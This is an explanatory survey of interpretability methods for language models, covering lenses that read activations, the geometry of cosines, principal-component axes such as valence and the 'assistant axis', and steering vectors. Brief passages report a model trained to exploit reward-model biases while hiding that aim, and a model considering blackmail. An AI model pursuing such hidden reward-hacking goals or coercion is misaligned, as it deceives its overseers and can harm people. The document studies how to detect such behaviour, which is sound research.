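The fitted line includes what later layers will compute from the activation, while the slope includes only what passes through more or less directly. The fitted line is therefore better for predicting what the model will answer, but the slope seems better for finding what the activation contains at this point.

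### The same activation in different words

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering the layers from 0 to 100. One of their prompts has the answer "red", which the model reaches by way of Mars:

| | Top words, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| J-lens | color, then Mars, then red |
| Logit lens | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then Mars, then red |
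| Tuned lens | red from layer 38 onward |

Someone who used only the tuned lens might conclude that the model computed the answer early and never represented Mars. "Mars" did appear in some of the tuned lens's readouts, but lower down the list.

*J-Space* (2026), an article by an outside writer, repeats the comparison on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the logit lens showed possible continuations such as "been", "not" and "a", while "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" was already the top word in layers 22 to 24.

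The choice of readout can matter for safety. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward system and to hide this aim. At the start of the model's responses, "reward" and "bias" were often among the top 25 J-lens words, even for unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem. The logit lens gave neither word at those positions.

To compare the lenses more systematically, the researchers wrote six sets of prompts whose intermediate steps they already knew. The J-lens recovered these steps best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last. At predicting the model's next token, however, the tuned lens was best at every depth and the J-lens was worst through most of the network. Which lens is best therefore depends on the task. The J-lens's readouts are also noisy in roughly the first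 third of the model, and the researchers could not make sense of some from later layers.

Nearly identical token vectors don't guarantee similar words. In the early layers, a token's vectors under the logit lens and the tuned lens had an average cosine of about 0.9, but the two lenses almost never gave the same top word. Nearly all of the difference came from b, the part of the tuned lens that is the same for every input. In these layers, the tuned lens mostly predicted common outputs without using the activation.

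### What the averaging selects

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, August 2026) gives a mathematical account of the J-lens. It treats the later layers as a function f that turns h into the average of the present and future final activations. The least-squares linear approximation to f has slope Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹, where Cov is covariance. A theorem by Charles Stein implies that this slope equals the average Jacobian if h is Gaussian. The J-lens would then be the best linear prediction of the model's upcoming output.

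The spider example shows why the Gaussian assumption matters. If s is 0 or 1 equally often, the fitted slope for "eight" is 2 and the average slope is 0. If s were Gaussian with the same mean and variance, some texts would fall at the switch, where the slope is very large. The fitted and average slopes would then both be 1.60, and both methods would yield "eight".

Yan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and derive the error it causes. In Qwen3-8B, this error and the error from nonlinearity were both larger in earlier layers, which may explain why the J-lens fails there. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that activations are well known to be non-Gaussian, with a few values far larger than the rest. If activations were close to Gaussian, it would also be hard to explain why the J-lens finds intermediate steps so well but predicts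 the next token so poorly.

Ostrow and colleagues instead ask which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length one, they write the size of the averaged effect as a product:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of v's effect on the final activations. The other two factors, each between 0 and 1, measure how much of the effect remains after averaging over later positions (ρ_τ) and then over contexts (ρ_c). Suppose a direction makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half. It affects every answer, but its average effect is zero, so it adds nothing to any J-lens score.

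The J-lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large and consistent. In four open models, J-lens directions had larger and more consistent effects than random directions, even on text that wasn't used to compute the lens. Other ways of averaging would favour other directions. For example, an effect that changes sign with every token cancels out in the ordinary average, but remains if we flip the sign of every second term before averaging. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that use different averages.

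Yan and colleagues also changed the average, keeping only the 20 per cent of position pairs with the largest Jacobians. They counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate step was among the top ten words. Averaged over six tasks, the count rose from 18.7 to 22.1, though it fell slightly on multi-step factual questions. *U-Space* (2026) mentions another variant, the R-lens, which limits how errors build up across layers and gives cleaner readouts in earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that their results changed little when they varied the recipe, for example by using medians instead of means. So the main findings don't depend on the exact formula, though the readout of a particular activation might.

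### More words than dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The J-lens vectors are therefore overcomplete, so there are many ways to write one activation as a combination of them.

Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "soccer", (0, 1) for "team" and (0.71, 0.71) for "football". We can write the activation (2, 1) exactly as 2 × soccer + 1 × team, or as 1 × soccer + 1.41 × football. If we allow only one word, the closest description is 2.12 × football. If we rank the words by their dot product with the activation, we get football (2.12), soccer (2) and team (1).

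*J-Space* narrows the options by allowing at most k words, all with positive weights, and calls the set of activations that fit such a description the J-space. The paper describes the choice of k as "somewhat arbitrary" and usually sets it to 25 or less. The researchers arrived at this number by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the description less than a random direction would, which typically happened at around 25 in the middle layers. Comparing with a random direction is a sensible control, but it doesn't make the description unique, as the example shows for k = 2.

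The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance, so most of what an activation contains has no J-lens description. That doesn't make the J-space part unimportant, since directions with little variance can have large effects. (Whether these directions cause what their names suggest is a question for intervention experiments.)

The J-lens is also limited because it has vectors only for single tokens. When a model considered blackmailing someone, the top J-lens tokens included the fragments "black" and "ext". In models that split numbers into digits, no single token stands for 22, so 22 has no J-lens vector.

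Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial remedy called the template lens. It uses a list of about 12,700 common words and computes a vector for each by averaging activations from just before the model would output the word. With this lens, they found "blackmail" directly. But someone has to choose the words beforehand, and the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts fit together. "Dog", "cat" and "chase" could describe either animal chasing the other. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether probes could recover which concept fills which role from the J-space part of activations. Across a wide range of settings, the probes' accuracy was at most 0.645, compared with 0.678 to 0.724 for a matched random subspace. This is good evidence that the J-space holds no more of this information than a comparable random subspace,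 at least in a form these probes can use.

### Why scores can stay the same while angles change

To find the J-space part of an activation, Gurnee and colleagues look for the nearest point in the J-space, so the answer depends on how we measure distance. Readout scores don't depend on this choice. Suppose we change the axes with an invertible matrix M, so that every activation h becomes Mh. A readout vector v must then become some v′ that gives the same score:

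v′ᵀMh = vᵀh for every h

The solution is v′ = M⁻ᵀv, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M with its rows and columns swapped. This works because (M⁻ᵀv)ᵀMh = vᵀM⁻¹Mh = vᵀh.

For example, the matrix M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1). Its inverse transpose, M⁻ᵀ, is [[1, 0], [−1, 1]].

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First activation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second activation | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
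| Cosine between the activations | 0 | 0.71 |
| First readout vector | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Second readout vector | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine between the readout vectors | 0 | −0.71 |

The first readout vector still gives 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, and the second readout vector still does the reverse. But after the change, a researcher who compares the activations would call the two concepts similar, while one who compares the readout vectors would call them opposed.

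*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a kind of converse. If two models give the same probabilities for every input, and their inputs and outputs are varied enough to fill the space, then their final activations can differ only by an invertible matrix. Their token vectors, measured relative to one reference token, then differ by the inverse transpose of that matrix.

Some common operations depend on how angles are measured, even though their descriptions don't mention angles. Yao and colleagues discuss the work of Andy Arditi and colleagues on refusal, which used one difference of means in two ways. Adding the vector to an activation doesn't require angles, but removing the part of an activation that lies along the vector does. If we remove the direction (0, 1) from the activation (1, 1), we get (1, 0). If we first apply M, remove the same direction on the new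 axes and then undo M, we get (1, −0.5). Adding and removing the vector may both work as experiments, but the result of removing it depends on which axes we use to measure angles.

J-lens vectors raise a similar issue, because they are readout vectors that researchers also add to activations. After the change of axes above, the first readout vector is (1, −1), while the activation it used to equal is still (1, 0). Adding the readout vector therefore no longer has the same effect.

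Whether the cosine between two directions is well defined depends on where in the model we measure it. We can change the axes of the final activations, or of the queries and keys, in ways that alter angles but leave the model's computation the same, so ordinary cosines there aren't a property of what the model computes. In the middle of the residual stream, the only such changes are rotations and uniform scaling, which preserve angles. Cosines there are therefore well defined, though that doesn't mean they measure similarity of meaning.

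### What cosines pick up in practice

Recommender systems are a simple example of the problem. Many predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. In 2024, Harald Steck and colleagues showed that cosines between such vectors can be arbitrary, because some training objectives leave the scale of each coordinate free.

Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. If we triple the first coordinate of every film and divide the first coordinate of every user by three, all predictions stay the same, but the films' cosine becomes 0.8. If we do this to the second coordinate instead, it becomes −0.8. The data on what people like can't tell us whether these films are similar, unrelated or opposite. (An objective that penalizes long vectors would prefer some scales to others, but the result would then depend on the penalty.)

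Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tried this on trained image classifiers by applying an invertible matrix to a layer's activations and its inverse to the weights that read them. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' activations changed by 0.13 on average. Each image kept roughly eight of its ten nearest neighbours. (Cain says that 28 per cent of the neighbours changed, but his overlap index counts each replacement twice.) The size of these changes depends on the choice of matrix, and a more extreme one would have produced larger changes.

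Large coordinates can distort cosines even if we never change the axes. The vectors (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.96, although they differ completely outside the first coordinate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) encountered this problem when comparing the directions of safety probes in a model and its successor. For one pair of models, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on how the data was split. The paper then divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the original model before comparing. This gives more stable results, but it is another choice of scale.

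### Letting the vocabulary define the angles

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a less arbitrary way to measure angles in 2024, which they call the causal inner product. It uses Σ, the covariance of the token vectors in the unembedding matrix. In place of the ordinary dot product of two readout vectors u and v, it uses

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Changing the axes also changes Σ, and the two changes cancel, so this product has the same value on any axes. For two activations h and g, the corresponding product is hᵀΣg.

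In the example with M, suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and their opposites. After the change of axes, Σ is ½[[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. The activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.71, but their new product is (1, 0) Σ (1, 1)ᵀ = 0, so they are perpendicular again.

For activations, the cosine based on Σ between h and g is the correlation between their scores across all tokens, so two activations are similar if they make the same tokens likelier. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) makes the related point that token scores, after subtracting their average, stay the same under any invertible change of axes, while ordinary distances generally don't.

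Park, Choe and Veitch call two concepts causally separable if either can change without the other, as a word's language and its grammatical gender might. They proved that such concepts are perpendicular under the causal inner product. But to derive Σ, they assumed that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary, so the right angles partly reflect this assumption. The angles also depend on which words are in the vocabulary, just as the measure of general intelligence depended on which tests were in the battery. Adding a thousand medical terms would change Σ, and therefore the angles between concepts unrelated to medicine.

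Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether this geometry helps carry concepts from one language to another. They took vectors for 27 concepts, such as the difference between male and female words. After rescaling with Σ, they used a Procrustes rotation to match one language's activations to another's, moved each concept vector across, and measured its cosine with the vector found directly in the second language. As a control, they repeated the test with Σ replaced by matrices that stretched space by the same amounts but along random directions.

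Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real Σ beat an ordinary Procrustes rotation 50.3 per cent of the time, and the fake ones beat it 51.0 per cent of the time. The average gain in cosine was about 0.001 for both. For this task, then, the directions that Σ singles out were no better than random ones.

This is weaker evidence against the causal inner product than it may seem. The concept vectors were differences between activations, but Acharya and colleagues rescaled them with the inverse square root of Σ, which makes ordinary dot products equal uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v, the version for readout vectors rather than activations. They also scored the results with ordinary cosines, which are the wrong measure if the causal inner product is right. The test was about translation between languages, so it didn't check whether separable concepts are perpendicular.

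Another of their findings fits the theory rather well. They ordered the directions of space by how much the token vectors vary along them, starting with the most, and took directions in that order until they had covered half of a given vector's squared length. For a typical random vector, the directions taken account for 76 per cent of the token vectors' variance. For concept vectors from activations, the figure was 93 per cent, so these vectors lie mostly where the token vectors vary little. Differences between token vectors showed the opposite pattern. We would expect this contrast from Park, Choe and Veitch's theory, which implies that multiplying a concept's readout vector by Σ⁻¹ gives its activation vector. The multiplication divides each component by the variance in that direction. With variances of 4 and 1, for example, the readout vector (2, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). Llama 3.2 3B, however,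 showed almost no gap between concept vectors and random ones.

### Tuning curves that the analyst assumed

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brain scans. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most to lines at one angle and less to others. A plot of a neuron's response against angle is called its tuning curve. A scanner measures only the combined activity of the many thousands of neurons in each small volume of tissue, or voxel. Researchers use inverted encoding models to try to recover something like tuning curves from these combined signals.

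The analyst assumes a handful of channels, each with a bump-shaped tuning curve centred on a different angle. The model is B = WC, where B contains the measured voxel responses, C contains the channels' responses to the images, and W contains the weights. The analyst estimates W by regression on one part of the data, then inverts it to turn the remaining voxel responses into estimated channel responses. These estimates usually look like neat bumps, and researchers have interpreted changes in the bumps' height or width as changes in how the brain represents the image.

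In 2019, Justin Gardner and Taosheng Liu pointed out that B = WC = (WA⁻¹)(AC) for any invertible matrix A. Channels with the tuning curves AC therefore fit the data equally well, and inverting the model then returns those curves instead, so the shape of the curve depends on which channels the analyst chose. In simulations, they assumed channels with two peaks and got back curves with two peaks, although none of the simulated neurons responded that way.

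Thomas Sprague, Geoffrey Boynton and John Serences replied that every model involves choices like this. Once the analyst specifies the channels, the result is unique, and we can calculate how it would change with different channels. They also argued that recordings from single neurons support the choice of bump-shaped channels.

This is a good defence of comparisons that use the same channels throughout. If two conditions produce different channel responses under one choice of A, they produce different responses under every choice, so the difference is real. But a description such as "the curve became narrower" may hold for one set of channels and not for another, so supporting it requires the evidence from single neurons, which the scans can't supply. Gardner and Liu suggested using the model to reconstruct the image's angle rather than the channel responses, since the angle doesn't depend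 on which equivalent set of channels the analyst picked.

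## What do the axes of a principal-component plot mean?

Researchers usually make a principal-component plot by recording activations under many conditions, such as stories about different emotions, and averaging them into one vector per condition. They then subtract the overall mean, keep the first two or three components, and name each one after the conditions at its two ends. Causes need not lie along principal components, as the example with four tests showed, so the names need other evidence to support them.

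### Valence and arousal in a language model

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 using 171 emotion words. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, averaged the results over all the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

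The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for 26 per cent of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 per cent and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. The researchers interpreted the two as valence and arousal. They checked this against human ratings of the 45 emotions that also appeared in an earlier study. The first component had a correlation of 0.81 with valence, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal.

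This is good evidence that the plane contains information about valence and arousal, but weaker evidence about the angle of the axes. If the two ratings are uncorrelated, and each component is uncorrelated with the other component's rating, axes halfway between the components would correlate at about 0.74 with positive and negative affect, the mood axes that Watson and Tellegen preferred. The components' own correlations with valence and arousal also average 0.74, so the ratings give little reason to choose one pair of names over the other.

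Sofroniew and colleagues also ran causal tests. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed text about an activity raised its preference for that activity, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it. These results support the names of the two emotion vectors, but they don't test the axes. The researchers didn't find the axes surprising, because they would expect a simple text-embedding model to produce similar ones from the same stories. If so, the axes may reflect the content of the stories more than anything specific to Claude.

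Later work gives more support for a valence axis than for an arousal axis. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found peak correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 between the first component and valence in two smaller models. The direction depended on the source of the stories, and stories written by Gemma gave a cleaner valence axis in both models. Even in Claude, arousal was split between the second and third components, in a mixture that changed from layer to layer.

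*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) also found valence on the first component and arousal spread over several later ones. Using regression to build each axis from many components raised the correlations with the model's own ratings to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Like a Procrustes rotation, regression finds the best match to a target, so we should expect some of this improvement whatever the model represents.

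*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared 21 combinations of a model and a source of emotional material. The correlation with at least one set of human ratings exceeded 0.8 in 14 combinations for valence, but in only four for arousal. Each correlation used just six emotions. Six pairs of unrelated numbers correlate that strongly, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time, so chance could account for some of the four. The first two components captured more than half of the variance in every combination, but they must capture at least 40 per cent, because six vectors span at most five dimensions after their mean is subtracted.

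### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the same approach to the characters that a language model can play. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and to answer 240 questions in each role. Another model filtered out responses that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role, treating full and partial role-play separately, and found the principal components of the resulting 377 to 463 vectors per model. They named the components by looking at the roles at each end:

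| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | role-playing to Assistant-like | role-playing to Assistant-like | role-playing to Assistant-like |
| Second | informal to systematic | collective to individual | collective to individual |
| Third | solitary to relational? | empathetic to blunt? | passionate to robotic? |

The question marks are the researchers' own. The roles fell in nearly the same order along the first component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The third components of Qwen and Llama had a correlation of 0.56, and Gemma's was nearly unrelated to either.

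A further test supported the name of the first component. Lu and colleagues recorded each model answering as its ordinary self, the default Assistant, which they had not used to find the components. The default Assistant lay very near one end of the range of roles on the first component, but at least 27 per cent of the way in from either end on each of the next nine.

They then defined the "Assistant Axis" differently, as the default activation minus the average of the fully played roles. In the middle layer, the cosine between this vector and the first component was above 0.71 in every model, so the two were less than about 45 degrees apart. That is close for a space with thousands of dimensions, but psychologists have argued for decades about axes separated by about 45 degrees.

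Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to claim another identity, while pushing activations towards it reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned the model a harmful character. Pushing activations along the first component had similar effects, but restricting activations along it prevented fewer harmful answers than restricting them along the Assistant Axis. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from others.

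Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means. This seems right, because the meaning of the axis then doesn't depend on which direction has the most variance. But we can calculate a difference of means for any two groups, so most of the evidence that this one matters has to come from the steering experiments.

They also fed the Gemma responses to the version of Gemma that hadn't been trained as an assistant. Its first three components were nearly the same as the trained version's, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and they suggest that the axes already exist after pretraining. However, both versions read identical texts, so the components could also reflect differences between the texts that almost any language model would represent. Their steering results are better evidence. Steering models without assistant training towards the Assistant end made them describe themselves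 more often as supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants.

### How the choice of items turns an axis

Suppose we place four emotions on a plane with valence as the first coordinate and arousal as the second: happy (2, 0), sad (−2, 0), alert (0, 1) and calm (0, −1). The squared coordinates add up to 8 for valence and 2 for arousal, so the first principal component is valence, which accounts for 80 per cent of the variance.

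Now suppose one researcher adds "afraid", "panicked" and "terrified", all at (−2, 2), while another adds "thrilled", "elated" and "ecstatic", all at (2, 2).

| Items | Angle of first component from valence | Share of variance | Items at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 0° | 80% | sad, happy |
| With three fear words | −33° | 82% | fear words, happy |
| With three joy words | 33° | 82% | sad, joy words |

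The first researcher might call the axis "threat versus safety", and the second might call it "enthusiasm". The two axes are 66 degrees apart, although the original emotions have not changed. The share of variance is the same for both, so it can't be used to detect the difference.

Something similar happened when Lu and colleagues replaced their roles with 240 character traits. In Gemma and Qwen, the first component ran from calm and methodical to edgy and mercurial. In Llama, it ran from diplomatic and supportive to flippant and petty. They see this as further evidence of an Assistant-like direction, since one end has the traits we would expect of an assistant. But without the earlier result for roles, "self-control" or "agreeableness" would have been more natural names for these components.

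The components also depend on whether the data are centred. If we added 10 to the arousal of all four original emotions and didn't subtract the mean, the first component would point along arousal and account for 98 per cent of the sum of squares. It would describe what the emotions have in common instead of how they differ.

Scaling can also change which component comes first. Tripling every arousal coordinate raises its sum of squares from 2 to 18, which makes arousal the first component. *A guide to inter-joint coordination characterization for discrete movements* describes the same problem in studies of human movement, where the variables with the largest range dominate unless researchers standardize them. Standardizing is harder to justify for a language model. Ordinary principal components rotate with the residual stream, but if we first divide each coordinate by its standard deviation,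 the result depends on the arbitrary coordinates in which the network's code stores the stream.

### When two variances are nearly equal

The direction of a component is also unstable if another has almost the same variance. Suppose the variances along two axes are a and b, and a small change in the sample gives them a covariance of c. The components then turn by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b)

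Suppose two perpendicular directions have variances a and b and covariance c. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.05, the principal axes are turned 3 degrees from those directions. With a = 1.05 and the same b and c, they are turned 32 degrees. If a and b are equal and c is zero, any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane is equally correct. This sensitivity when variances are close may be why arousal moves between the second and third components in Claude.

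The months of the year are a case where theory predicts equal variances. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. The paper proves that if it depended only on that distance, a simple word-embedding model would represent the months with sine and cosine waves, which come in pairs with equal variance. The first pair places the months on a circle, and the paper reports such circles in large language models too.

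One analysis might therefore return axes from January to July and from April to October, which we could call "winter to summer" and "spring to autumn". Another might return axes from March to September and from June to December. The circle is the same in both, and only small irregularities in the data determine which axes we get.

### Waves without a cause

In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, later components complete two, three or more cycles per year. A single variable, the time of year, produces them all, so we shouldn't look for a separate concept behind each one. In other data, components can be waves even when nothing behind the data goes up and down.

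*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves that when a point takes many independent random steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps, its position along principal component k follows the curve cos(πkt/n), where t is the current step and n is the total number of steps. Component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 per cent for the first component, 15 for the second and 7 for the third.

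Points close together in time on a random walk are also close together in space. The biggest difference is between the beginning and the end, so the first principal component falls steadily from one to the other. The second, which must be perpendicular to the first, separates the middle from both ends. A plot of the two looks like a U, which we could easily mistake for a process that changes course halfway through. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, then over enough steps the first component follows the drift, but the remaining components still form waves.

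The proof came from work on how a network's weights change during training, but it applies to any such sequence of vectors. If a model's activations wander gradually over a long conversation, we should expect similar curves.

The same problem occurs in neuroscience and genetics. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example in which every neuron has the same bump-shaped response, but at slightly different times. A slightly shifted bump is roughly the original plus a small multiple of its slope, so the slope appears as a second component even though there is only one signal. People who live near each other tend to be genetically similar, and Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) explain in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* that this alone can produce wave-like maps that researchers may mistake for traces of migration.

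Datasets with very different structures can have the same principal components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, give three that do: a Gaussian cloud, a set of separate clusters and the outline of a dinosaur.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes that when waves are an artefact of smooth data, each component has its own frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. But in a network that had learned to predict properties of atomic nuclei, the first two components of the vectors for proton numbers separated even numbers from odd ones. A pattern that alternates at every step is the fastest possible wave, so smoothness can't explain why it appears so early.

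### Two definitions of a language subspace

A researcher who wants the directions for a particular concept can use labels instead of hoping that the concept accounts for the most variance. But labels still allow different definitions of those directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding the directions for language in four open models, using the same mathematics problems in eleven languages.

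The first method looks for overall differences between languages. It averages the activations for each language and finds the main directions in which these averages differ. With eleven averages, there are at most ten such directions. The second method looks for shifts in the activations that recur when problems are translated. It subtracts from each activation the average over all translations of the same problem, rescales the remainders to equal length, and finds their principal components.

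Punglia and colleagues evaluated each subspace by taking the difference between the activations for two translations of a problem and calculating what share of its squared length lay inside the subspace. They also tested random directions and the top principal components of all the activations, which were found without language labels. They used ten directions and measured each model at the middle layer where the first method captured least. On problems not used to find the directions, the first method captured 24 to 45 per cent and the second 30 to 46 per cent. The unlabelled components captured more than the first method in two of the four models, but less than the second in all four. In a related test on one model, ten random directions captured only 0.3 per cent.

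So the comparison with random directions makes both methods look much more specific to language than they are. The two methods may also have found different directions, even though the amounts they captured rose and fell across layers in almost the same way, with correlations of at least 0.988. Two subspaces can each capture 30 per cent of a difference without overlapping.

Punglia and colleagues then removed ten directions and tested a probe that they had trained beforehand to recognize the language. These were its accuracies, with guessing at about 9 per cent:

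| Model | Language averages | Translation differences | Unlabelled components | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 36% | 44% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | 24% | 30% | 19% | 100% |
| R1-Distill | 95% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1 | 34% | 49% | 29% | 100% |

In three models, removing the unlabelled components reduced the probe's performance about as much as, or more than, removing the "language" directions. New probes trained after the removal were more than 99.7 per cent accurate in every test. Plenty of information about language therefore remains outside either subspace, so it would be misleading to call one of them "the language subspace".

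### What survives a rotation

Suppose we turn the axes of Claude's emotion plot by 45 degrees within their plane. Some descriptions of the plot remain true, and others don't:

| Unchanged | Changed |
|---|---|
| The plane and its 41 per cent of the variance | The split into 26 and 15 per cent, which becomes 20.5 per cent each |
| Distances between emotions in the plot | The order of emotions along each axis |
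| Clusters and circles | The names of the axes |
| How well position in the plane predicts human ratings | The correlation of each axis with a given rating |

Saying that valence and arousal can be read from the plane is therefore safer than saying that they are its axes. The safer claim still applies only to a particular plane, because a different list of emotions can tilt it. If the second and third components have similar variances, a small change in the data can also replace much of the second with the third.

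The distances also leave out the 59 per cent of the variance that lies outside the plane. Any two emotions are at least as far apart in the full space as they are in the plot, and two that look close together may differ greatly in the directions the plot drops.

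## Can interventions show which directions a model uses?

Interventions may help us choose between equally good descriptions, because the effect of adding a vector to a model's activations doesn't depend on the axes we use to describe the vector. But they may not settle the choice, because very different vectors can have the same effect, and a vector can produce the expected effect through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

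### How many vectors have the same effect?

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can never identify a unique steering vector.

Their argument uses the Jacobian, here the table of slopes from an activation's coordinates to the model's outputs. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the only output is a formality score, equal to the first coordinate plus twice the second. Adding (1, 0) raises the score by 1. Adding (2, −1) does nothing, because 2 − 2 = 0. So (1, 0) + (2, −1) = (3, −1) also raises the score by 1, and we could add any other multiple of (2, −1) instead. The vectors that leave every output unchanged make up the Jacobian's null space. If J is the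 Jacobian, v is a steering vector and v₀ is in the null space, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that language models have such vectors. A model has tens of thousands of outputs, one per token, and only a few thousand dimensions, so the null space may contain only zero. The Jacobian also differs from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to be in the null space for every prompt. Finally, the Jacobian accurately predicts the effects of small interventions only.

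To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath collected activations for 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations varied noticeably. They found about 60 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, and between 116 and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B, and treated the rest as having no effect. But a direction in which activations don't vary can still affect the output if an intervention changes the activations along it. The sample size also limits the count, because 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions. With one activation per prompt, this method would classify at least 95 per cent of Llama's dimensions as having no effect, whatever the model did with them. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check their estimate against the Jacobian.

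They also tested the claim on behaviour. For each of five traits, they computed a steering vector as a difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts, added a random vector at right angles to it, and had classifiers rate the resulting texts. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and they count anything below 0.2 as negligible. However, the random vectors had length one, and adding a vector that short would turn a steering vector of length ten by only 6 degrees. A rating of one trait, such as formality, also doesn't measure other changes to the text.

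In another test, they used random vectors of the same length as the steering vector and measured how much the scores of all tokens changed. A vector from the null space would not have changed them.

| | Adding the steering vector | Adding a perpendicular vector as well | Replacing the steering vector with a random one | Replacement, as predicted by Pythagoras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
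| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 | 163.6 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 | 135.4 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 | 153.0 |

For formality in Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved the scores almost as far as steering did (40.93 against 43.73), and for truthfulness it moved them further than steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that the perpendicular vector moved the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. Replacement has two effects, because it removes the effect of steering and adds the effect of the random vector. If these effects have the sizes in the first two columns and are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives the values in the last column, which are close to what they measured. So the perpendicular vectors seem to be as disruptive as any other random vectors, and the results show no sign of a null space.

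They also compared each difference of means with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d between the texts steered with each was always below 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors were 123 degrees apart and d was 0.19. This could mean that the model responds to both vectors in the same way, or that neither changed the sentiment much. We can't tell which by comparing the two steered texts with each other.

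Successful steering narrows down the direction a model uses much less than we might hope. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using vectors computed from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors for one behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. They worked more reliably when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. We could still try to distinguish between two equally effective vectors by measuring what else each one changes.

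### Perfect detectors that don't control

A probe shows that activations carry some information, and an intervention can show whether the model uses it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, even on questions it wasn't trained on. Yet the model made up an answer about 70 per cent of the time.

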